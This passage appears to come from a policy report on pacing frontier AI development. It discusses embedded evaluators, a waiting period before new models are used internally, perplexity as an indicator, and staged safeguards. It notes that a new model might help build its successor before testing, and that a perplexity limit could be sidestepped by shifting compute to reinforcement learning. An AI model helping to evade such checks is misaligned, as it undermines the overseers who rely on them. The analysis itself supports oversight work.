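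As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, embedded evaluators were the only pacing measure that Anthropic was prepared to adopt on its own in October. They should help with both level jumps and fast growth if they see each new model promptly and the company can't stop them from raising an alarm.

### Testing before internal use

A developer could also test each new model before using it for research. This works even for a jump nobody predicted, because the test comes after the jump but before the new model can help build its successor. Testing just before public release is too late, because the model may already have helped by then.

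Amodei announced a version of this rule in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He argues that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon.

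Two weeks is enough for many automatic tests, but short for work that experts have to judge or for repairing a serious fault. A 90-day wait would be long enough for the safeguards in the earlier calculation. Neither wait delays growth by its full length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. A wait therefore helps more with a jump in one model than with a fast trend across many models.

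Anthropic exempts safety, security and alignment research from the 14-day rule. There are good reasons to use the best model to find security flaws, but the exemption means a model with unexpected abilities may be running inside the company before the tests are complete. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as exempt and which as capabilities research, and that nobody outside the company can tell whether it follows the rule. An embedded evaluator with access to usage records could check both how Anthropic classifies the work and whether it follows the rule.

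The same objection applies to Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improves the security of its models' weights and their alignment. Outsiders never saw the original date. Tech Trenches concedes that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had already described a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. At the current pace, the time horizon grows by about 30% in six weeks. A postponement of that length can allow time to finish one late safeguard, but it doesn't reduce the next model's gain.

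### Smoother indicators

Some warnings fail because the company measures only the final outcome. On the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack, Mythos Preview would have triggered a policy based on complete runs when it arrived in April. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, would have triggered a policy set at half the steps. But partial credit gives no warning of a real jump, because performance on the parts of the task also stays low until the new model arrives.

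OpenAI has proposed a much broader indicator. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, the company published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time, called on others to do the same, and suggested using this to pace development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones.

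This figure could show early that pretraining is improving faster, and a company can calculate it without writing difficult tasks or paying people to attempt them. Comparing companies would require a shared set of texts that none of them had trained on, and an adjustment for differences in how they divide text into tokens.

A limit on perplexity is a weak safeguard against sudden abilities. Like loss, perplexity is an average, and learning a rare but dangerous skill might hardly change it. It also leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. If developers slowed pretraining to meet the limit and put the saved compute into reinforcement learning, progress on the agreed measure would slow while their agents kept improving quickly. Perplexity is more useful alongside tests of dangerous abilities than as the only trigger for safeguards.

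### Whether gradual progress leaves time to adapt

Some people find the absence of a jump reassuring because, if each model is only moderately better than the last, developers can learn from the failures of weaker models, improve their safeguards, and estimate when they will need the next ones. Amodei's case for pacing depends partly on this. He argued in September that progress would still seem fast after a slowdown, and that the industry must use the extra time wisely, as quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). He also believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

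Gradual growth makes a safety margin more dependable. Under a steady trend, a company that knows the doubling time can work out when to start preparing, and small errors set it back by weeks. If capabilities jump, it has to guess the size of the largest jump in advance.

Even gradual growth can be too fast for institutions to keep up with. If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, it grows about a hundredfold in the two years that a law might take to pass and come into force. Regulators who wait for a dangerous ability to appear before they start drafting would be too late under steady growth as well.

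Gradual progress doesn't make anyone act either. Anthropic approached its threshold over several months. The company's public report in August put the speed-up below two, and by METR's calculation the private figures implied 1.97. Under a policy with a single threshold at two, a difference of 0.03 determines whether stronger safeguards are due, though nobody can measure the speed-up that precisely. The company could instead strengthen safeguards in stages, for example by adding some at a speed-up of 1.3, more at 1.6 and the rest before two. Measurement errors would then matter less, and if the speed-up jumped past several stages at once, some safeguards would already be in place.
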